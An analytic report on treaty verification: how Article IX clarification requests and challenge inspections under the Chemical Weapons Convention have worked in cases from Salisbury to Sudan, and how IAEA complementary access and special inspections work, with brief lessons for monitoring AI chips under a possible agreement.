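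Two other paragraphs help states in a weak position. Under paragraph 3, a state may ask the Council for help in clarifying a doubt, and the Council must share any relevant information it holds. Under paragraph 5, a state that others suspect may ask the Council to clarify its own case. None of these steps affects a state's right to demand a challenge inspection of another's territory.

### Private questions about declarations

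Members have to declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. Some anomalies in these declarations have ordinary causes. For example, a ministry may overlook a factory or misread the quantity of a chemical above which it has to declare a site.

In 2003 the United Kingdom described questions it had privately asked other governments about their declarations. Some governments replied in writing, some arranged site visits, and some revised their declarations. Other cases remained unresolved.

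A revised declaration is about the best result a consultation procedure can produce, because it corrects the record without anyone alleging a violation. The British account is therefore the best evidence that paragraph 2 works for routine problems, although it comes from the government that asked the questions. The open cases are harder to interpret. A government that receives an unsatisfactory answer can take the question to the Council, but every member then learns of it, and the government may decide that a small gap in a declaration isn't worth the dispute.

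### Salisbury, where Britain did not use Article IX

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet laboratories had developed. On 12 March, the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was very probably responsible. She said the Russian state had either carried out the attack or lost control of the nerve agent, and she gave Russia until the end of the next day to say which. Britain also invited OPCW experts to identify the chemical for themselves.

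Britain did not send a request under Article IX. Russia complained that Britain should have used paragraph 2 and waited ten days for a reply. The text favours Britain on the narrow legal point, because states only "should" try bilateral clarification first. May's question also resembled a clarification request, since it allowed for an explanation other than state guilt. But she asked it in public with a deadline of little more than a day, which would have made it very hard for a government that had lost control of a nerve agent to admit the loss.

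Ten more days would probably not have changed Russia's answer, but they would have deprived it of the useful argument that it was ready to reply and nobody had asked in the proper way. Britain could have sent the request and still invited the OPCW's experts at once, because paragraph 2 does not require a state to stop taking other steps while it waits. In June 2018 Britain and its allies went straight to a special session of the Conference, which adopted a decision on the threat from chemical weapons use. They needed other states' votes for this, but they did not need to have made a clarification request first.

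### Navalny and the counter-request

In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before an air ambulance took him to Berlin. A German military laboratory concluded that he had a novichok nerve agent in his body. The OPCW took samples at Germany's request, and its laboratories also found a nerve agent of this type.

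In early October 2021, 45 states put four questions to Russia under paragraph 2. They framed these as questions about national implementation, which is each member's duty to outlaw and investigate chemical weapons offences on its own territory. Russia could have answered by describing a criminal investigation, without conceding that any official had been involved.

The reply did not satisfy them. In a statement that November, the United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia had made no attempt to answer the four questions and had instead attacked other states and the Secretariat. Russia maintained that it needed information from abroad before it could investigate. Britain called this implausible, because Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken their own samples. Britain also referred to "Russian State responsibility" for the attack. This weakened the careful framing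 of the questions, since Russia could see that the government presenting them had already decided it was responsible.

Russia had meanwhile used paragraph 2 itself, sending questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden on 7 October. All four replied on 18 October. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021) accepted that the replies were on time but called them "bereft of substance". Russia still wanted the exact composition of the substance in Navalny's samples and the identity of a person who had accompanied him to Berlin. It also asked about Maria Pevchikh, an associate of Navalny who had told the BBC that she brought a water bottle from his hotel room to Germany. German chemists had reported traces of the nerve agent on the bottle. Germany answered that no German officials had been on the aircraft and that Russia already had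 what it needed to investigate.

Britain wrote again on 5 November. Ten days later, Russia repeated its questions in its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (2021) and quoted the convention's words about "information sufficient" to answer a doubt. Each side was now accusing the other of not providing sufficient information, and paragraph 2 does not give anyone the role of deciding between them.

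A counter-request of this kind is lawful and takes little effort. It lets a state under suspicion claim to be the one still waiting for an answer, and it shifts the argument from that state's conduct to the accuser's evidence. Some of the questions may also be reasonable. The composition of the poison matters to a criminal inquiry, and according to Russia, the OPCW had removed the formula from its published report because Germany insisted. Governments have good reason not to publish a nerve agent's formula, but that reason applies less to sharing it confidentially with another government. The identity of a passenger, however, had little to do with what Russian police had done in Tomsk.

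Article IX does not suspend a state's duty to reply while its own questions are pending, so Russia still had to answer after making its counter-request. The counter-request also made the dispute much harder for outsiders to follow, because they now had two lists of unanswered questions to compare.

A proposed visit led to the same kind of argument. Russia asked the OPCW for technical assistance, including a joint examination of Navalny's remaining samples at a laboratory in St Petersburg. The Secretariat did not accept the terms. Britain said Russia had effectively blocked the visit, while Russia said the Secretariat had refused to help.

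### Riot control agents in Ukraine

In October 2023 a group of states led by Germany used Article IX to ask Russia about riot control agents in Ukraine. The convention lets police use chemicals such as CS, a tear gas, but forbids armies from using them as a method of warfare. Having CS grenades is therefore not evidence of a violation, so the question was what soldiers had done with them. Both sides took the dispute to the Council.

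Physical evidence came instead from technical assistance visits, which a member may ask the OPCW to make on its own territory. Ukraine did so three times. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) describes the third visit, which followed an incident on 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka. Ukrainian investigators had collected seven samples, including two grenade shells, soil and plants. The OPCW team confirmed that the chain of custody was intact, and two laboratories separately found CS in the grenades.

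The OPCW needed only Ukraine's consent for this work, so Russia could not delay it by withholding an answer. The results showed that CS had been present at a front-line position, but not who had used it. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General for a mechanism to identify those responsible, and the Secretariat advised Ukraine to raise the idea with other members. In the same week, Russia asked for its own assistance visit, to hand over evidence it said it had gathered on Ukrainian territory. By October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches of the convention since the full-scale invasion.

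### The requests to Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In spring 2025 the United States announced its determination that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan in 2024, accused the government of using them and imposed sanctions. Sudan's foreign ministry did not believe the allegations, but on 29 May the government formed a national committee to investigate them.

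Three African states, not the United States, started the Council procedure that followed. In its request of 4 June, Mauritania cited the findings of other members and asked three numbered questions. Two were whether anyone had used or deployed chemical weapons in the conflict, and whether Sudan possessed any or knew of any on its territory. The remaining question covered what rules the national committee would follow, how it could be impartial when the ministry had already dismissed the allegations, when it would finish, whether it would issue progress reports and whether independent investigators would take part.

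Chad sent a request on 11 June and Benin on 16 June, according to OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), and Guinea-Bissau wrote in support. The Council's chairperson forwarded the requests to Sudan through the Director-General. The Secretariat's note on this is dated 17 June, thirteen days after Mauritania wrote, so it is unclear whether Mauritania's request reached Sudan within the 24 hours the convention allows. The chairperson sent Sudan's separate replies to all members on 23 June. France (2025) confirmed that Sudan had met its deadline.

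The Council's report records that Sudan answered but does not include the answer. Other governments' remarks suggest that the national committee featured prominently in it. France hoped that the committee would dispel any doubt. Speaking for Britain in *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Lillie urged Sudan to follow through on its commitment to investigate. The Council, of which Sudan was a member, noted the requests and the replies in July and kept the matter on its agenda.

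Sudan Tribune's *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim* (2025) reports that Sudan then asked Washington, on 10 July, for the information behind the accusation. This was a fairer request than some of Russia's in 2021. Two days earlier, then Director-General Fernando Arias had told the Council that the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated evidence of chemical weapons use in Sudan. Sudan also had some reason to doubt the motives of at least one state questioning it. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of arming its enemy through Chad, Sudan Tribune later reported.

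The case moved slowly after the replies. In October 2025 Sudan said that its committee was still working in difficult wartime conditions. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (March 2026), the United States asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions and to work with the OPCW. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026), Sudan said in July that it was ready to cooperate and had never meant the committee to replace the convention's procedures.

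Journalists then reported new evidence, which allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises. In September 2026 *The Washington Post* described documents that Middle Eastern security officials had provided. These pointed to 290 chemical munitions and to chlorine that suppliers had shipped for civilian use. Experts the newspaper consulted found the documents credible, but said that a definite conclusion would require access to sites and witnesses. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substance or conclude that it had been a weapon. Chlorine makes such a conclusion especially difficult because water companies and factories use it lawfully.

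At the Council's October session, Belgium complained that Sudan's replies did not match the seriousness of the published information, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX. Sputnik's report of her remarks does not name those members or date their requests, so she may have meant the requests of June 2025 or newer ones. She had met Sudanese representatives and offered technical help with their investigation. She also called on members with relevant information to share it with the Secretariat.

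Sudan told the same meeting that its committee had "initiated the necessary measures" to verify the allegations, according to a Sudanese state news agency report on allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). By then, eighteen months had passed since the government formed the committee, and nearly as long since Mauritania asked for a timetable. Under paragraph 7, Mauritania had been able to seek a special session of the Conference since early August 2025, but it would have needed the support of 64 other states.

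### What the ten-day deadline secures

The deadline does get governments to reply. The four European states answered Russia on the eleventh calendar day, the tenth being a Sunday, and Russia did not object. Sudan answered on time. In 2021, Britain complained about the content of Russia's reply but did not allege that it was late.

A prompt reply has some value even when it is a denial, because it gives other states a claim to test, as the Soviet answer about the launch-control silos did. A missed deadline is also easy to recognise, so a state cannot ignore a question and later claim it was still considering its answer.

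The deadline does much less to improve the quality of the answer. Paragraph 2 requires "sufficient" information, but the replying state is the first to judge what is sufficient, and the requesting state can disagree but neither it nor anyone else can overrule that judgement. The requesting state's opinion carries more weight under paragraph 4, which entitles it to have the Council ask again if it finds an answer inadequate. However, the second reply has no deadline and may be as uninformative as the first.

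Ten days is also too short for some questions. A ministry can check a declaration against a factory's records in that time, but no government could properly investigate a wartime attack. An honest government and a guilty one might therefore each reply only that it had begun an inquiry. Article IX sets no later deadline for the results, so Sudan could meet its deadline in June 2025 and still be describing the start of its inquiry in November 2026.

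The choice of question affects how useful the reply is. Mauritania asked about use and possession, and a flat denial would have answered both questions. Mauritania also asked about the committee's timetable and progress reports. Those questions were more useful because they called for commitments that other states could check later, although the Council did not turn them into deadlines for Sudan.

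An AI chip agreement could avoid part of this problem by defining in advance what counts as a sufficient answer for common anomalies. For an accelerator that stops reporting, it might require the repair log, the serial number of the failed part and a date for restoring the chip to monitoring. If the log were missing, State A could ask for it without arguing that the whole reply was inadequate. Such a list would have helped little with Salisbury or Sudan, where each event was unusual and the doubt was about a deliberate act. It suits chips better because the same few faults would recur every day across a large fleet. If the cause were still unknown after ten days, the agreement could accept an interim reply but require a final one by a second fixed date.

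## Why no state has used the challenge inspection

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could demand access to the suspected sites in Sudan. Article IX lets a member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any place on another member's territory where it suspects a violation. The suspected state has no right to refuse. Some draft AI agreements copy this procedure.

No state is known to have used the challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that from 1997 to July 2025 members requested neither a challenge inspection nor the related investigation of alleged use. No request had become public by early December 2026, and a request would be hard to hide because it goes to the Executive Council's 41 members as well as the Director-General.

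### From request to report

The procedure is in paragraphs 8 to 25 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Part X of the convention's Verification Annex adds most of the deadlines. The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the site and the rule in doubt, and give the information behind the suspicion. The site's exact location can come later, as long as the state receives it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

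| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour and checks that it is complete. |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council may vote to stop the inspection. |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the host the request and the location. |
| Arrival at the point of entry (hour 0) | The host accepts the requested perimeter or starts negotiating another. |
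| Hour 12 | The host must have begun recording vehicles that leave the site. |
| Hour 24 | Perimeter talks at the point of entry end. |
| Hour 36 | The host must have brought the team to the perimeter, either the agreed one or its own alternative. |
| Hour 108 | The host must have given access inside the requested perimeter. |
| The next 84 hours | The team inspects. Only the host can agree to an extension. |
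| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report. |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report. |

With the minimum notice, up to 120 hours can pass between the host learning the location and the inspectors going in. Nobody has to record departing vehicles during the first 24 of those hours, so the host could remove a few drums or documents, though a production plant is much harder to move. The whole process, up to the team's departure, can take eight and a half days.

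The perimeter talks can delay the inspectors but cannot keep them out. The host's alternative perimeter must enclose the whole of the requested one, so it mainly keeps the team further away during the talks. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the alternative perimeter, it becomes final, but the host must still give the team access inside the requested perimeter.

Managed access applies inside that line. The host may shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means.

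The requesting state may propose an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal. The report also assesses how much access and cooperation the host gave. Without that assessment, an obstructive host might benefit from a report that found nothing.

### Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes

The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and nine of them can let the inspection proceed by abstaining. The inspectors continue their preparations while the Council deliberates.

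The Council normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, a state requesting an inspection would need 28 votes in favour, and the request would fail if 14 members withheld their support. Under the challenge procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it, so a government with good evidence can get inspectors to the site even if it has few allies.

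The drawback of this design is that a hostile government can send inspectors to another state's military base. Managed access gives the inspected state some protection, and the Council's review of the final report gives it more. The Council has to consider whether there was a violation, whether the request was within the convention's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council examines whether that state should pay some of the costs.

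No request for a challenge inspection has ever reached the Council, so its votes cannot explain why the procedure is unused. Governments have chosen not to request an inspection.

### The cost of accusing and the risk of being wrong

A request is a public accusation, and some governments treat it as a hostile act. John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained in January 2002 that some members wrongly described challenge inspections as "tantamount to an abuse of political power". Tucker (2002) quotes the speech in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* and expects political considerations to influence when a state makes the first request and against whom.

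But governments often make accusations without requesting an inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, which Iran denied, but Washington never asked for an inspection to settle the question. Nor did Cuba when it accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base. The charges against Iran have continued. *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a list of articles from the Washington think tank FDD, includes a February 2026 call for an immediate investigation into whether Iran had used chemical weapons on protesters. In the same month, five European governments accused Russia of killing Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog.

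In these cases the governments had already made their accusations and faced the political consequences. An inspection would have added a test whose result they could not control. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies that pointed to a violation. A guilty state could present such a report as an acquittal. An accuser whose information was wrong would be in a worse position, because a clean report would also weaken its next accusation.

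This explanation fits the Iranian case well, although it is an inference from what Washington did. The need to protect intelligence would also fit. A requesting state has to supply "all appropriate information" to support its concern. Tucker's workshop used an invented case in which the American suspicion rested on infrared images, an intercepted call between two plant managers and a paediatrician's conversation with a chemical worker. Describing the call would reveal that someone was listening to the host's telephones, and describing the conversation could put the worker in danger. The word "appropriate" allows the state to withhold some of this, but the Council might consider a request with too little information frivolous.

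Tucker also mentions fear of a retaliatory inspection. There is no direct evidence for this, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The closest parallel is Russia's counter-request over Navalny's earlier poisoning, which was a list of questions. A counter-inspection would be more intrusive, especially for a country with many secret sites.

British trials suggest that a prepared host can handle a challenge inspection. John Walker, a Foreign Office arms control specialist, told the workshop that trial inspections at British government sites had found no building too sensitive for some form of access. The trials also showed that when the host helped too much, inspectors began to feel steered. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States have run trials too, so several governments have had a chance to learn what an inspection would expose.

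The risk of being billed for an abusive request probably deters almost no government. An honest suspicion that turns out to be mistaken is not abuse, and the sum would be small for a government that can afford satellites. A Council debate about whether the request was abusive would be more embarrassing than the bill, which again points to the fear of an inspection that finds nothing as the explanation.

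### Should the United States have challenged Syria in 2018?

On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead. The article takes up a question from Paul Walker, a chemical disarmament specialist, who asked why the United States did not have the sites inspected if it knew enough about them to bomb them.

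The strikes largely rule out a wish to protect intelligence as the reason in this case, since they revealed which sites the three governments suspected. Time was not a serious obstacle under the treaty's timetable either. If the governments had made a request on the morning of 8 April and a team had landed 24 hours later, Syria would have had to let it in by the evening of 13 April. The inspection would have ended by the morning of 17 April.

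The Barzah research centre outside Damascus, one of the three targets, also shows why an accuser might fear an inspection that finds nothing. The OPCW was already inspecting the centre under a Council decision of November 2016, and its visit in November 2017 found no listed chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the convention. The accusers therefore had to defend a strike on a site where inspectors had recently found no problem, and Greengarden uses that result to question the choice of target.

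The clean result was open to doubt. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria that its first visit would be on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and the team did not get in until 25 February. Syria therefore had more than five weeks to move anything incriminating. The inspectors did not see every area, although the Council had called for unfettered access to all buildings. Finding a store of chlorine, the most likely thing to be there, would have proved little without evidence of what it was for.

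The same facts weaken the case for a challenge. On paper, inspectors at Barzah already had wider access than managed access would have given them. A challenge would have shortened the notice, but only if Syria had respected the deadlines during a civil war. It would have tested the American claim about Barzah better than a missile strike could, and it could also have covered the two targets near Homs. But the three governments said they were responding to repeated attacks on civilians, and inspecting a laboratory would not have punished or stopped those attacks. Greengarden doubts that the missiles stopped them either, since Syria had repaired an airbase within hours of a similar American strike in 2017.

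### Substitutes that need no challenge

The best-supported explanation is that states have substitutes for the challenge inspection, because governments have used them. The OPCW lists special missions over the past decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries were not the suspected party. Britain and Ukraine used technical assistance visits to get laboratory results without Russia's cooperation.

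In Syria, the OPCW created one team to establish whether attacks had happened and another to establish who was responsible. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a January 2026 report on an attack in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, more than nine years earlier. The report found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder there, injuring 35 people.

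The substitutes are slow. In March 2026 the Secretariat was still discussing legal and technical points of the assistance visit that Russia had requested in July 2025. In November, Izvestia's *Следствие везли* (2026) reported that Moscow expected the visit in 2027.

Delay can also destroy evidence when the host is cooperating. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the new Syrian authorities to keep them in place, and both sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from gas cylinders, and the officials opened an investigation.

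More fundamentally, an assistance visit requires the host country's consent, so inspectors cannot use one to reach a suspected factory in an unwilling country. The availability of substitutes is therefore a much better explanation for the lack of a challenge inspection over Salisbury or Ukraine than for the lack of one over Iran.

Sudan is the hardest case to explain. The alleged attacks took place on the suspected government's own territory, so nobody else can invite the inspectors. Inspectors would also have specific places to look. allAfrica reports that the documents described by *The Washington Post* pointed to two sites linked to making and testing munitions. A team of former OPCW officials said that clinic records at the Al-Jaili oil refinery, if they survive, could show what injured about 20 workers in September 2024. Washington's accusation and much of the intelligence are already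 public.

Even so, governments have kept to softer measures. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* demanded that Sudan publish the findings of its own investigation. In March 2026 the then Director-General said that the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further activities and had no authority to act on its own initiative. The most likely remaining reasons for not requesting a challenge inspection are the danger of working in a war zone and the difficulty of proving chlorine use. The United States also didn't need an inspector's report to impose sanctions.

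### Does an unused right still deter?

Supporters of the procedure can argue that it works even if no state uses it. A government planning a secret nerve agent plant has to assume that inspectors could be inside within days of a request, so it has to pay for concealment. Bolton called challenge inspections a deterrent as well as a way to find facts. Outsiders cannot measure any deterrent effect, because they cannot count the plants that governments decided not to build.

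Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts feared the challenge inspection provisions would lose all political credibility unless a state used them soon. No state has done so in the more than 24 years since. Syria is the clearest evidence against the view that they deter violations. Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention and after the OPCW had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile. That evidence is more about open use in a war than about hidden production, which the challenge inspection was mainly meant to catch.

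The right to request a challenge inspection probably still makes a large secret programme more expensive, but the argument that disuse has weakened its deterrent effect is stronger. The right deters violators only if they believe that some government will make a request, and they have now watched governments decline to do so over Iran, Syria and Sudan. Disuse also makes the first request harder. Tucker expected the first inspection to set the tone for all later ones and to be a precedent for other regimes, including the IAEA's special inspections. A failure would damage the convention, so a cautious government has good reason to wait for a perfect case.

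Using challenge inspections regularly to settle minor doubts might have prevented this, since an inspection that happens every year gives others little reason to suspect the state that receives it. The convention makes regular use difficult because a challenge inspection may address only possible noncompliance, and the requesting state has to name the rule the other state may have broken.

### Readiness and money

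The Secretariat still trains for challenge inspections, although no state has ever requested one. In the year to July 2025 it held an introductory course on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use for 11 staff, and a workshop for 16 people. Ten others practised setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic. In Slovakia, 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios with live chemical agents. Trials of whole inspections have been small. Those Tucker reviewed used teams of about ten, while the workshop estimated that its invented chemical complex would need 30 inspectors.

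Missing paperwork in member states may be a bigger problem than training. The OPCW gives these figures for 31 May 2025, out of 193 members.

| Arrangement | States that had made it | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year, multiple-entry visas for inspectors, or no visa needed | 144 | 49, of which 29 gave visas for a year or less |
| A designated point of entry | 142 | 51 |
| Standing or fast-track clearance for special flights | 94 | 99 |
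| Radio frequencies for the team, or a quick way to get them | 86 | 107 |

With 12 hours' notice, a missing visa or flight clearance could delay a team more effectively than a vote in the Council. The host could blame ordinary bureaucracy, and the other members would then have to interpret the delay as well as the original anomaly. The convention already requires members to arrange visas and flight clearances, so they could close these gaps without negotiating anything new.

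Money became a more urgent problem in November 2026. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members on 23 November that she had instructed every branch of the Secretariat to pause operational work from 1 December while it reviewed the situation and its plans for 2027. She said the pause would be unavoidable if the overdue money did not arrive soon.

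The government that owes the most has also publicly accused Iran, Syria and Sudan. Article IX makes no exception for a shortage of funds, so the Director-General would still have to prepare a team if a valid request came in December 2026.

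## IAEA questions, complementary access and special inspections

Every year, IAEA inspectors visit sites to settle doubts, and no government has to accuse another first. The agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. Its staff compare what a state has declared with everything else they know about that state, and raise any questions themselves.

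Two agreements set out what IAEA staff may do. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors verify it. A state can also adopt an Additional Protocol, which requires it to declare such things as uranium mines, fuel research and factories that make centrifuge parts, and to let inspectors into more places. The agency's Board of Governors approved a model text for the protocol in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had a comprehensive agreement in force, and 137 of them also had a protocol.

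### The agency's words for a doubt

Most of the agency's terms for a fact that doesn't fit don't imply guilt. A discrepancy, for example, often arises when a plant takes stock of its material. Suppose a plant's books show 1,000 kg of uranium powder, but it finds only 997 kg. If its measurements have a combined standard error of 2 kg, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 kg or more in either direction in about 13% of stocktakings. If the standard error is 0.5 kg, chance can hardly explain the gap. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a statistically significant difference may mean loss, theft or diversion, and somebody has to investigate it.

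Two other terms, "question" and "inconsistency", come from the Additional Protocol. A question is about whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. An inconsistency is a conflict involving that declaration, such as a satellite image showing a building that the declared site plan omits.

The IAEA classes a question or inconsistency as a possible anomaly only if follow-up has failed to resolve it, so the term applies later and is more serious than in ordinary speech. Under the agency's glossary, any failure to reach a safeguards objective in a state is also a possible anomaly, "regardless of the reason". An earthquake or a war could cause such a failure without any wrongdoing by the state.

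### From a question to a visit

The table sets out the steps. Paragraph numbers refer to the model safeguards agreement, and article numbers to the Model Additional Protocol.

| Step | Legal basis | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state adds to or clarifies a report or declaration | Paragraph 69, Article 2.c | 30 days from the request | Agency staff |
| The state gets a chance to clear up a question or inconsistency | Article 4.d | None | Agency staff |
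| Complementary access | Articles 4, 5 and 6 | At least 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours in some cases | Agency staff |
| The agency reports back to the state | Article 10 | 60 days for activities, 30 days for results | Agency staff |
| Special inspection | Paragraphs 73 and 77 | Consultation "forthwith" | The agency, with the state's agreement |
| Demand for urgent action | Paragraph 18 | "Without delay" | The Board |
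| Noncompliance finding and referral | Paragraph 19 and the agency's statute | None | The Board |

The IAEA can ask a state for an amplification, which supplies more information, or a clarification, which resolves a question about information the state has already given. The state has thirty days to reply, three times as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but the agency staff who ask the question can also judge the answer. If it is inadequate, they can ask again, request a visit or leave the matter open in their evaluation of the state.

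Sometimes the state must report an anomaly before the agency asks about it. If an unusual incident suggests that nuclear material may be missing, or if the containment around it has changed unexpectedly so that somebody could have removed some, the state must send the agency a special report within 72 hours. A broken enclosure around an AI accelerator would be a similar event, and the state could report it before anyone has found the cause.

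Under Article 4.d, the agency must give a state a chance to clear up a question or inconsistency before requesting access. It can request access first if it thinks delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for instance because evidence might disappear. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. When the agency first questioned Iran about possible undeclared material in 2019, it gave Iran detailed information on which it had based its requests, according to the IAEA (2025).

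### Complementary access and the rule against routine checking

If the answer leaves doubt, the agency can use *complementary access*, a short-notice visit under the Additional Protocol. It must give at least 24 hours' written notice that states its reasons and planned activities. But if inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

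Article 5 lets inspectors visit any part of a declared nuclear site, as well as mines, closed facilities and other declared locations, such as a factory for centrifuge parts. Article 5.c is the broadest provision, because it lets the agency take environmental samples at any location it names in the country, declared or not. The samples are usually cloth wipes of walls and equipment, on which a laboratory can find single particles of uranium. If the samples don't resolve the question, inspectors may look around and measure radiation at the same location.

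The state can send officials with the inspectors if they don't slow the inspectors down, and it can request managed access to protect its secrets. If it cannot open a declared factory or a location that the agency has named, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example by letting inspectors take samples from the building next door.

Article 4.a forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may not work through a declaration entry by entry, visiting every place on the list. They need one of three grounds:

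- At nuclear sites, mines and similar places, they may choose locations selectively, to make sure that there is no undeclared material or activity.
- At other locations, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve.
- At a closed facility, they may confirm that it is still out of use.

The rule spares states and companies a permanent audit, but it also means that a request to see a parts factory implies a doubt, since the agency could not have made the request otherwise. A visit to a nuclear site implies no particular suspicion, because the agency can choose those sites selectively. To make every visit look ordinary, an agreement would have to allow some visits without a reason at all locations like the parts factory.

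Even so, complementary access is routine. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, lists complementary accesses separately from inspections and design checks in its overview of the IAEA's work that year. By contrast, no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

After a visit, the agency has 60 days to tell the state what it did. Once it establishes a result on any question or inconsistency, it must report that result within 30 days. Statements after ordinary inspections follow a similar timetable and record whether the agency has resolved any discrepancy.

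The agency also draws a conclusion about each state once a year. In 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. No government had to treat this as an accusation. The agency can withhold the broader conclusion for years while it asks more questions, which gives a state a reason to answer them.

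### Special inspections, the Board and the Security Council

A *special inspection* is either additional to the routine inspections or covers places they don't. The agency may seek one to verify a special report, or because the information it has, including the state's explanations, isn't enough for it to do its job. The comprehensive agreement grants this power, so it also applies to states without an Additional Protocol. Special inspections have been uncommon, according to IAEA guidance.

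The state and the agency must first consult, and the agency then gets extra access "in agreement with the State", which gives the state something close to a veto over that access. If the state refuses, the agency can take the dispute to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can also decide that action by the state is essential and urgent, and demand it without waiting for the arbitrators.

The Board has 35 member states and can find a state in noncompliance by a simple majority of those voting. The IAEA's statute then requires it to report the matter to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but each of its five permanent members can block them. Governments that have alliances to protect can therefore end up deciding a technical question.

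### The particles at Fordow

Fordow was an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. In November 2022 Iran began enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow.

On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way substantially different from what it had declared. The next day, they took environmental samples at the plant's product sampling point. The samples included particles enriched to 83.7%, which is near weapons grade. These particles could have come from a deliberate test of higher enrichment or from a brief, unintended rise in enrichment, which can happen when operators start up a centrifuge cascade or interrupt its feed.

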